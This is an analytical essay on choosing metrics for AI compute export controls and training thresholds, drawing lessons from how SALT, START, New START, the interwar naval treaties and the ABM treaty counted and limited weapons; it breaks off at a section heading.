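# Choosing metrics for AI compute controls that track dangerous capability and resist redesign

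## What a control metric is and what it must do

A control metric is the measured quantity that determines whether a rule applies to a chip, a cluster of chips or a training run. Governments that want to restrict the hardware behind dangerous AI need one because an exporter or customs officer can apply a rule about operations per second but not one about "hardware that might help build dangerous AI".

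In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, restricted sales to China of AI chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept the score and slowed the links. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the A800 and H800 that Nvidia then sold in China as basically the same chips as the restricted ones. A year later BIS reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips under its limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it removed link speed from the test.

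The 4,800 and the 600 were thresholds, the values at which the rule began to apply. The quantities they applied to were both proxies. BIS worried about AI models that could help design weapons and fight wars, but it measured specifications listed on a chip's datasheet. Nvidia changed the chip in a way that greatly altered one proxy but barely affected the underlying ability. This kind of redesign causes much of the difficulty in choosing a metric.

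Three kinds of rule depend on such metrics. Export controls limit what a company may ship and to whom. Laws on AI developers impose duties, such as safety evaluations and incident reports, for models that took more than a set amount of computation to train. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Proposed international agreements would have states limit training or hardware and check one another's compliance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a threshold.

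A note on names. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage with "super intelligence", or SI. So when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it means AI chips and servers. Some agencies still write AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*

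### What an AI chip does, and what a rule can limit

An AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers. The basic step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which counts as two operations. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of these steps at once. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also contained tensor cores, units that process whole blocks of numbers at once. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each first-generation tensor core did 64 of these steps per tick of the chip's clock. With hundreds of tensor cores and more than a billion ticks a second, a chip can perform more than a hundred trillion operations per second. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion.

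That figure is for 16-bit numbers. A chip's top speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Shorter numbers take less silicon to multiply and less memory to hold, so the same chip runs at different top speeds at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. The US measure, total processing performance (TPP), accounts for this by multiplying the speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the 4,800 threshold.

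A processor fetches most of the numbers it works on from separate memory chips beside it, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters when a job is too big for one chip.

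A rule can also use performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into the same area. Using die area raises the question of what counts as one chip, since some products, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2024, join more than one die. US rules add up the performance of everything on a shared circuit board, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the controls by splitting a fast chip into slower pieces and mounting them together.

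### Training and inference

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters as it processes data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

Rules about training usually use total operations (FLOP), and rules about hardware use operations per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse, but the total is the rate multiplied by running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one A100 running for a week at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chips running for one week, or 5,300 running for ten. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom work at their peak.

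The two activities load the hardware differently. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results, so the developer needs fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast links together. For inference, memory bandwidth often matters more than processing speed, as the Council on Foreign Relations fellow McGuire argues in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model fills 50 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each fragment of a word. With a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second, it can go through the model 40 times a second, and so write 40 fragments a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. (Serving many users at once spreads each reading across all of them, which brings arithmetic speed back into play.)

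### Where along the chain to count

Several steps separate a chip from a harm. A buyer assembles chips into a cluster, a developer uses the cluster for a training run, the run produces a model, and someone uses the model to cause harm. A rule can be based on a measurement at any of these steps.

| Step | What a rule can count | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Speed, bandwidth, performance density | US export controls since 2022 |
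| Cluster | Summed speed of linked chips | US remote-access rule of November 2026 |
| Training run | Total operations | EU AI Act |
| Model | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Heim and Koessler's proposed second filter, after a compute threshold |
| Use | Number of users, type of user, purpose | End-use conditions in export controls |

Counting something late in the chain puts the metric close to the harm, but what it counts is hard to measure, and the measurement may come too late. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that current techniques for examining the inside of a model are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. Hardware is much easier to observe because it is physical, fills large buildings, and cannot be copied like a file, and because a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

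Counting early also has a drawback, because a rule on chips depends on assumptions about every later step: that the buyer is who it claims to be, that nobody ships the chips on to a third country, that a restricted company cannot rent the same power through the cloud, and that it cannot pool many weaker chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these assumptions and finds that export controls do not themselves provide a way to check any of them. BIS has been adding checks piecemeal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies where a data centre, or several linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. About 2,400 A100s provide that much.

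### Which danger the metric stands for

Before choosing a metric, a drafter has to decide what it is a proxy for. "Dangerous AI capability" covers at least three different things, which require different hardware.

One danger is that somebody trains a new dangerous model. The natural quantity to measure is the total number of operations used in training. For hardware, the equivalent is the combined speed of chips with links good enough for them to work as one machine. Interconnect bandwidth therefore matters in a way that it doesn't when each chip does a separate job.

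Somebody might also run very many copies of an existing model, say to search for flaws in software around the clock. The model may be stolen, or its developer may have published it for anyone to download. A limit on training operations does nothing to prevent this, because the training is over. Memory bandwidth, memory size and the number of chips become more important, while fast links across an entire data centre matter less because the copies can run separately.

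The last is that a country accumulates a large stock of computing power, whatever it later does with it. The quantity to measure here is a sum. McGuire argues that aggregate computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, is the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production. A count of chips alone can be very misleading. On his most generous assumptions, the Chinese company Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, against 4.5 million for Nvidia, which is 18 percent of Nvidia's output by count but only about 5 percent by computing power. A limit on the speed of each chip does not cap the stock either. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow Nvidia's H200 chips into China. McGuire estimated that three million of them would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

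People who support the same rule may have different dangers in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it was revising its limits to make sure they covered chips for AI training. McGuire says the same controls are meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run models at scale, which includes inference. A metric can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly, and some disputes over whether the chip controls "work" are about which purpose to judge them by.

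### Four tests for a metric

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a useful metric because, among other reasons, it tracks risk, is hard to circumvent and can be verified by outsiders. They treat updating thresholds as a separate challenge. Four tests along these lines apply to any control metric, whether for a chip, a cluster or a training run.

A control metric should track the danger, so that a higher reading means more of the ability the drafter is worried about. Where it doesn't, the rule catches harmless things or misses harmful ones. In 2023, BIS wanted to reach weaker data-centre chips. CSET points out that cutting the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued products, so BIS added performance density and a condition about whether the maker designs or markets the chip for data centres. Even a sensible metric tracks that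 ability imperfectly. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H200, but McGuire reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek assessed it as performing only 60 percent as well.

A control metric should also be hard to redesign around without losing dangerous capability, however much or little engineering time the redesign takes. The test is how much of that capability remains in the best product a designer could sell just under the threshold. For the 2022 limit on link speed, nearly all of it remained. Training compute does much better, in Heim and Koessler's view, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. The 2023 chip limits fall somewhere between. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) credits them with covering the relevant chips, so that widespread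 smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That seems right for training but too generous for inference, because the limits did not include memory bandwidth. Nvidia went on to sell China the H20, a cut-down H200 with less than a sixth of its processing power.

Smuggling leads to the third requirement, that an outsider can check the metric. An inspector can compare a chip with its published specifications. It is harder to establish where a hundred thousand chips are and what they are computing, and between rival states the check has to work without trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and link monitors that engineers could fit to existing hardware, but these would not reveal what computation is under way. Expert estimates for verification built into the chips run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". This requirement often conflicts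 with the first one. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that memory and interconnect figures are a better guide to what a cluster can do, but still prefer plain operation counts as the trigger because the other figures are complex and vary too much. Heim and Koessler similarly put tests of a model's abilities second, because such tests track the risk more closely but nobody can run them before the model exists.

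Finally, the metric should keep its meaning over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a fixed limit on training operations allows increasingly capable models. Chips also get faster, and at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip in five years will be about eleven times as fast as today's. Whether faster chips are a problem for the metric depends on the danger being controlled. If the aim is to keep a rival behind, a fixed chip threshold gets stricter every year as the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, which proposed policy changes could shrink to 3.54. If the aim is to keep everyone below some absolute level of capability, what matters is how much a buyer can do with many chips that stay under the threshold, not how fast the newest chip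 is.

It is also not obvious which way a threshold should move. Heim and Koessler see algorithmic progress as a reason to lower the training compute threshold, but they would raise it if models above it proved to pose little risk, or if falling costs meant that the rule covered many small developers. The EU lets the European Commission change the AI Act's threshold by a delegated act, without taking the whole law back through Parliament.

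## How SALT, START and New START counted weapons

American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators worked for four decades on the conflict between tracking a danger and letting an outsider check the measurement. Each side feared the other's nuclear warheads but could see mostly silos, submarines and aircraft. So negotiators needed a countable item, which is the physical object counted under a treaty, and an attribution rule, which assigns the same capability to every item of a type, whatever a particular one holds.

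### Silos and submarine tubes

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles, but did not limit warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives ceilings of 1,054 silos and 710 submarine tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 950 submarine tubes for the Soviet Union.

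SALT limited launchers because they were easier to verify than warheads. Nobody could check warhead numbers without on-site inspection, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains, and the Soviet Union refused to allow it. According to Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977), some American arms controllers concluded in about 1965 that they could verify limits on launchers without inspectors, but the United States kept asking for inspections until 1970. Both sides then settled for "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase for satellites, radars and other intelligence equipment, and promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites could photograph a silo under construction but not a missile inside a factory. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, a hostile account, calls the choice of launchers "a curious kind of convenience".

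The number of launchers was a fair proxy for the number of warheads while each missile carried one, but by 1972 that was changing. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. American launcher numbers had not risen since 1967, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, but the warheads on them multiplied. A silo refitted with the Minuteman III, the newest American land-based missile, held up to three warheads instead of one and still counted as one launcher. In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), American officials prepared for the criticism that the Soviet Union could catch up on MIRVs while the United States could not catch up on launcher numbers. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* judges that the growth in warheads seriously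 undercut the value of the launcher limits. The launcher count didn't cause the build-up, since the Americans had tested MIRVs before the talks opened, but it left out the fastest-growing part of both arsenals, so both sides could add warheads without cheating.

The count also left out spare missiles. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, a 1980 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described a Soviet exercise in reloading SS-18 silos and complained that counting launchers instead of missiles almost invited a sudden break-out from the ceiling. By then, negotiators had tried to close this gap in SALT II, the successor agreement, which forbade each side to store extra missiles at launch sites or develop rapid-reload systems.

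### The type rule

President Carter and the Soviet leader Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The United States never ratified it, though both governments said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The treaty allowed each side up to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Within that total, at most 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of those could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, including no more than 820 launchers of land-based ones.

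Satellites could show the lid of a silo but not how many warheads the missile underneath carried, so the negotiators agreed on two presumptions. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the owner had also flown it with one. If a launcher had ever contained or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used only for testing and training.

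Tests are a good basis for a presumption because they are hard to hide. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, describes how American radars, ships and satellites tracked Soviet tests. They could detect the warheads directly or infer the number from the movements of the "bus", the stage that aims and releases them one at a time. The parties capped most missile types at the highest number of warheads tested by 1 May 1979, which was ten for the Soviet RS-20. In later tests, every aiming-and-release manoeuvre counted as a warhead even if the bus released nothing, so neither side could practise for twelve warheads while releasing only ten.

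A type rule depends on how "type" is defined. For land-based missiles, the parties counted a missile as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or payload differed by more than five percent from those already tested. Without such a definition, an owner can escape a type rule by renaming a weapon.

The presumption could overstate how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three. The parties recorded the figure of seven, and the United States separately promised not to exceed three.

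### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule was hardest to apply at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. A US intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, listed 120 launchers there in October 1972, all for the SS-11, a missile without MIRVs. By 1976 the fields had 180 launchers, all of which looked like those for the SS-19, a missile the Soviet Union had tested with six warheads. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Secretary of State Kissinger that some held SS-11s and some SS-19s, "with no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation said most of the missiles were not MIRVed and wanted to treat the two fields as a special case.

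The Americans wanted all 180 launchers counted. In September 1977 Foreign Minister Gromyko told Carter that the question was "artificially contrived", because American satellites could tell the launchers apart by visible features. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he still agreed to include every launcher in the two areas in the 820, linking this to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. He had reason to call the decision painful, since the 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the Soviet allowance for MIRVed land-based missiles. If the Soviet account of the mix was true and still held, more than 90 of them were for missiles with one warhead.

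For future silos, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* (1978) instructed the American delegation to seek an agreement that the two kinds of missile would never again be placed in launchers that looked the same from the outside. The final text requires a visible difference for any launcher that either side built, converted or significantly altered after the treaty took effect. The owner therefore had to build in that difference or accept the higher count.

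### Bombers with a difference

The same problem was worse for aircraft, because one airframe can be a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to the other side's satellites that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. Missing bomb-bay doors would qualify, but a different paint scheme would not, because paint doesn't affect what an aircraft can do. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers built on a bomber airframe, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

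The standard was looser in places. Any externally observable difference was enough to distinguish existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles from existing bombers without them. The US Air Force therefore gave its cruise-missile B-52Gs a curved fairing where the wing meets the body. Satellite analysts could identify these aircraft by the fairing, but it did not prevent the Air Force from putting cruise missiles on the others. Some cases were settled purely by bargaining. The parties exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, by name, and left the Backfire, a bomber whose range they disputed, out of the count. Brezhnev gave Carter a written promise not to raise the Backfire's production rate, and separately confirmed at the summit that it would not exceed 30 a year, according to papers collected by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

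### START I and the bomber discount

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, added warheads to the count. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The parties still attributed warheads to missiles, agreeing on a number for each existing type, so every deployed Minuteman III counted as three warheads.

For new types of missile, the text published by Equipo Nizkor, a human-rights organisation, attributes to each missile the highest number of warheads flight-tested on that type. It also sets a minimum for owners who test with few warheads. Where this minimum applies, the number may not be lower than 40 percent of the missile's payload divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For example, a missile with a 2,200-kilogram payload that has flown with a single 200-kilogram warhead counts as carrying four,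 because 40 percent of its payload is 880 kilograms, or the weight of 4.4 such warheads.

Bombers got much gentler treatment. Already in 1977 Gromyko had proposed counting a bomber full of cruise missiles as one MIRVed unit, as another memorandum from the Office of the Historian shows, and SALT II did so. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986 the Soviet Marshal Akhromeyev offered to count a bomber carrying only bombs as a single weapon within the 6,000. An American negotiator, in a memoir published by the US Army Corps of Engineers, calls this a "pleasant surprise". The argument for a discount was that bombers take hours to arrive, can turn back and have to get past air defences, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack. Under Article III of START I, a bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead. An American bomber with them counted as ten, though it could carry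 up to twenty, and a Soviet one as eight, though it could carry up to sixteen. (Above 150 such American bombers, or 180 Soviet ones, the number for which each was actually equipped applied.)

"Downloading", or removing warheads from a missile, posed the opposite problem. An owner who takes two warheads off a three-warhead missile wants the missile to count as carrying one, but the warheads may be stored nearby, and the platform that holds them (the "bus") still has room for them. START I therefore let each side claim credit for at most 1,250 removed warheads, on a few existing types of missile, and no more than four per missile. For the Minuteman III, and for any other missile reduced by more than two warheads, the owner had to destroy the bus and fit a new one. Land-based missiles of the same type with different attributed warhead numbers could not share a base, which avoided a repeat of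 the problem at Derazhnya.

### New START and its expiry

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For missiles, the parties gave up attribution and counted the warheads actually on board, which was possible only with inspection. Each side declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and each could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, the hosts opened its front end with the warheads covered to protect secrets, and the inspectors counted them. If one missile in ten had carried more than its declared number, ten random checks would have had about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one.

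New START still attributed one warhead to each bomber. Neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day, so a count of the weapons actually on board would usually have been zero. The table shows how each of the three treaties would count 100 of each weapon. SALT II counted launchers and bombers, while START and New START counted warheads.

| 100 of each | Weapons on board when loaded this way | SALT II | START I | New START |
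|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bombers with 16 bombs each | 1,600 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each | 300 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each | 100 | 100 | 300, or 100 with download credit | 100 |

Under START I, one unit of the allowance covered one missile warhead, two cruise missiles or sixteen bombs. New START counted missile warheads exactly but was less accurate than START I for bombers carrying cruise missiles. Better inspection improved the count only where there were weapons for inspectors to examine.

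Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Mayhew and colleagues reported in April that nothing had replaced it, while many nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals and some were raising their stated ceilings. The two governments can still count each other's silos and submarines from space, but they depend on intelligence estimates for the number of warheads inside, much as they did in 1972.

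### Would the rules work for chips?

Four working rules follow from this record: counting what the other side can see, presuming the highest capability that anyone has tested, requiring the owner to show any difference, and expecting forces to shift towards whatever the count leaves out or discounts. The evidence for the last rule is uneven. The growth of MIRVs, which SALT I did not count, is strong evidence for it, but the American bomber fleet shrank under START I and New START despite its discount, because money and strategy mattered more than the counting rule.

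The test for bombers applies fairly well to chips. The slower links of the A800, Nvidia's export version of the A100, were an observable difference, at least to anyone with the datasheet and a test bench. But if the mission is training large models, BIS's 2023 finding suggests that the difference wasn't functionally related to it. A drafter using the SALT II standard would have presumed that every product with the A100's silicon had the A100's capability unless Nvidia proved that a particular version could not train large models. The equivalent of the Derazhnya rule would be to count all chips as restricted when restricted and unrestricted ones sit in identical halls and the owner won't let anyone look inside.

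AI chips suit this kind of counting much less well than launchers did. SALT II dealt with about 2,400 objects a side, most of them fixed in the ground or the size of a submarine. Nvidia produced about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 alone, and a person can carry one. An inspector who lost track of one percent would miss 24 launchers but 45,000 chips, enough to pass the EU's training threshold within a few weeks. In 1977, Perry already doubted that satellites could give enough assurance about "newer, more readily concealable weapons", by which he meant missiles far bigger than a chip.

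The Mershon Center paper argues in reply that verification doesn't have to catch every violation, only a significant one in time to respond. A new missile had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If American intelligence had an even chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four only about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). Someone might also notice a secret AI cluster at several stages, from the chip factory to the power supply. But the calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and a government that has learned to hide one stage has probably learned something about hiding the next. The argument is also weaker for chips that were made openly and then diverted, since they skip the stages that are easiest to watch.

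The analogy between missiles and chips seems weakest on testing. A missile could not safely carry more warheads without new flight tests, which the other side would see. But a chip's buyer tests it in private, and better software can raise its useful output years after the sale. "Highest tested capability" would therefore have to mean the highest capability anyone has demonstrated on that chip, and someone would have to keep checking for increases.

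Arms-control scholars are divided on how much of this applies to AI, sometimes within one paper. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think AI will be hard to control because it is general-purpose and still changing, and because compliance is hard to verify. Private companies develop most of it, and the more widely a technology spreads, the more countries have to agree. They note that simple bans have generally held up better than rules with exceptions. The American and Soviet treaties worked with very complicated rules, but they had only two parties and limited what each could build in peacetime, not what it could use in war. Lamberth and Scharre also warn against defining a changing technology in technical terms. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at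 Ypres. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind, whatever their power.

Even so, the possible ways they list to verify a future agreement include restrictions on computing hardware and on externally observable features of AI-enabled weapons. Restricting hardware would partly address their objection about numbers. Very many people can write AI software, but one company makes most of the advanced chips, so a small group of governments could cover most of the supply.

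Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84. They chose the weights during a two-day research sprint, so the gap between the two means little, but the general pattern is plausible, with the strictest systems mostly between Washington and Moscow and weaker ones in treaties among many states, even for equally dangerous weapons. They attribute this to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the same incentive and ability to demand access. They expect reporting duties and checks triggered by set events to transfer to AI, but expect deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain or justify.

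The Soviet Union accepted the higher count at Derazhnya because it wanted the treaty, which also limited American forces. China, by contrast, has not agreed to the American chip export controls and gets nothing from them, so it has no reason to make its data centres easy to tell apart. The US government can require Nvidia to show a difference, because Nvidia needs its licences, but it cannot require this of whoever owns the chips after they arrive.

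## How limits on size, range and power held up in earlier treaties

SALT and its successors mostly counted weapons. Chip rules more often limit how capable each chip may be, so their closer precedents are agreements that capped a ship's weight, a radar's power, a missile's range or a centrifuge plant's output. Engineers designed around the limits in all of these agreements, as Nvidia did in 2022, but the results varied widely.

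### Ten-thousand-ton cruisers

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were starting a naval race that none of them could comfortably afford. They feared the fighting power of one another's fleets, and they used weight and gun calibre as proxies for it. The Washington treaty of February 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns (ibiblio, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

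A ship's weight depends on what is in it, so the parties defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the complete ship with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship ever sailed in that state. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that the Americans objected to counting fuel because their ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, an American ship would have had to give up guns or armour that an Italian ship, built for short trips in the Mediterranean, could keep. Japan's cruiser Mogami, officially 8,500 tons, carried more than 2,200 tons of oil that this definition left out.

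The parties capped the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers, because Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire and the others would not accept so many. Cruisers were limited only ship by ship, and the delegates based that limit on an existing British class, the Hawkins. Navies then built up to the limit. By 1927, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991), the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and Japan was building or planning eight. Earl Jellicoe, the British admiral, complained in a report preserved in *New Cruisers* (Papers Past) that the limit had made nearly every cruiser in the Royal Navy obsolete at once.

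U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argues that the treaty's drafters had unknowingly forced a new type of ship on the world. Every navy felt it needed some because they were the most powerful cruisers allowed and because other navies had them. An American naval constructor called the type "artificial" because designers had sacrificed protection to fit high speed and heavy guns into the permitted weight. The treaty was probably not the only cause. The US Navy's senior advisory board ranked these ships second only to battleships, and it also wanted large cruisers because of the width of the Pacific.

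The definitions also left loopholes. In 1922 the parties defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the carrier total. Japan began building one, the Ryūjō, in 1929. The 1930 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefined a carrier as any warship designed exclusively to carry and launch aircraft, "whatever its displacement".

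The London treaty also capped cruiser tonnage and split cruisers into two groups, those with guns above 6.1 inches and those without. Japan could have twelve of the first group, and Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* reports that it had used up this allowance with its previous class, but it still had tonnage left for the second group. The Naval Staff ordered four Mogami-class ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, in five triple turrets, and specified that shipyards must be able to replace these quickly with twin 8-inch turrets. In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired, the navy made this change on all four ships. NavWeaps records that it reused the old mountings on the Yamato-class battleships, among other places.

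The Japanese cruiser Mogami complied with the calibre limit for as long as the limit existed, so an inspector who measured its guns in 1935 would have found nothing wrong. But Japan had already designed the ship to take larger guns than the limit allowed.

The weight limit was harder to cheat. The Naval Staff wanted more in an 8,500-ton ship than earlier designers had fitted into 10,000 tons, and by 1931 the design had reached 9,500. The builders welded the hull to save weight, but the hull deformed on trials, and a typhoon then badly damaged the first two ships. After strengthening, the second pair weighed 11,200 tons. The parties had to tell one another each new ship's length, width and draught, so a rival could estimate its weight. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by reporting a false draught, but not much more.

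The limits on battleships held for about fourteen years. Navies scrapped ships as the 1922 treaty required, according to a 2010 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, and historians generally agree that the treaties reduced military spending but did not stop competition in design. The system ended over the ratio between fleets, not because redesign had made tonnage meaningless. Japanese delegates walked out of the follow-up talks in January 1936 because they wanted parity with the United States and Britain.

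### The power of a radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 confined American and Soviet missile defences to small areas. A country can build interceptor missiles fairly quickly, but the large radars that guide them take years. A country that already had the radars could therefore turn a local defence into a national one at short notice. To prevent this, the negotiators limited phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets at once.

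The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) defines a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. With listed exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million.

The reason for multiplying the two comes from physics. Suppose a radar has to search a patch of sky every *t* seconds. With mean power *P*, it has energy *Pt* to spread over the patch. At distance *R* the patch has an area of Ω*R*², where Ω is its angular size, so a target that reflects like an object of area σ sends back *Pt*σ/(Ω*R*²). By the time the echo returns, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*², and an antenna of area *A* catches its share:

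received energy = *PA* × *t*σ / (4πΩ*R*⁴)

A radar's search performance depends on power and antenna area only through their product. A larger antenna makes a narrower, more intense beam, but the radar has to point that beam in more directions to cover the same sky, so concentrating the beam gives no extra benefit for searching.

A radar with a mean power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 30 square metres has a potential (power times antenna area) of three million, exactly the treaty's limit. If the treaty had limited only power, to 100,000 watts, a designer could have built an antenna of 300 square metres and detected the same target from 78 percent further away, because range grows with the fourth root of potential and the fourth root of ten is 1.78. Under the actual limit, a designer who wants that antenna has to cut the power to 10,000 watts, which leaves the search range unchanged.

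The product of power and antenna area is a poorer measure of how well a radar tracks a target it has already found. The beam can then stay on the target, so a narrower beam helps, and the strength of the echo depends on the square of the antenna's area. With ten times the antenna area and a tenth of the power, the product would stay at three million, but the radar could track 78 percent further. This redesign would be hard to hide because satellites can see a very large antenna, but it would not have exceeded the treaty's limit.

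The best-known violation involved a dispute about a radar's purpose, which nobody could determine from its product of watts and square metres. The parties had exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and they allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States called it a violation in 1984, and the Soviet government admitted this in 1989, according to the summary *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The parties had dealt better with another exemption, for radars that take measurements in weapons tests. The Federation's *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) records that such a radar could exceed three million watt-square metres only if it stood at an agreed missile-defence test range.

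The United States wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty ended when the six months' notice ran out in June 2002.

### Trading payload for range

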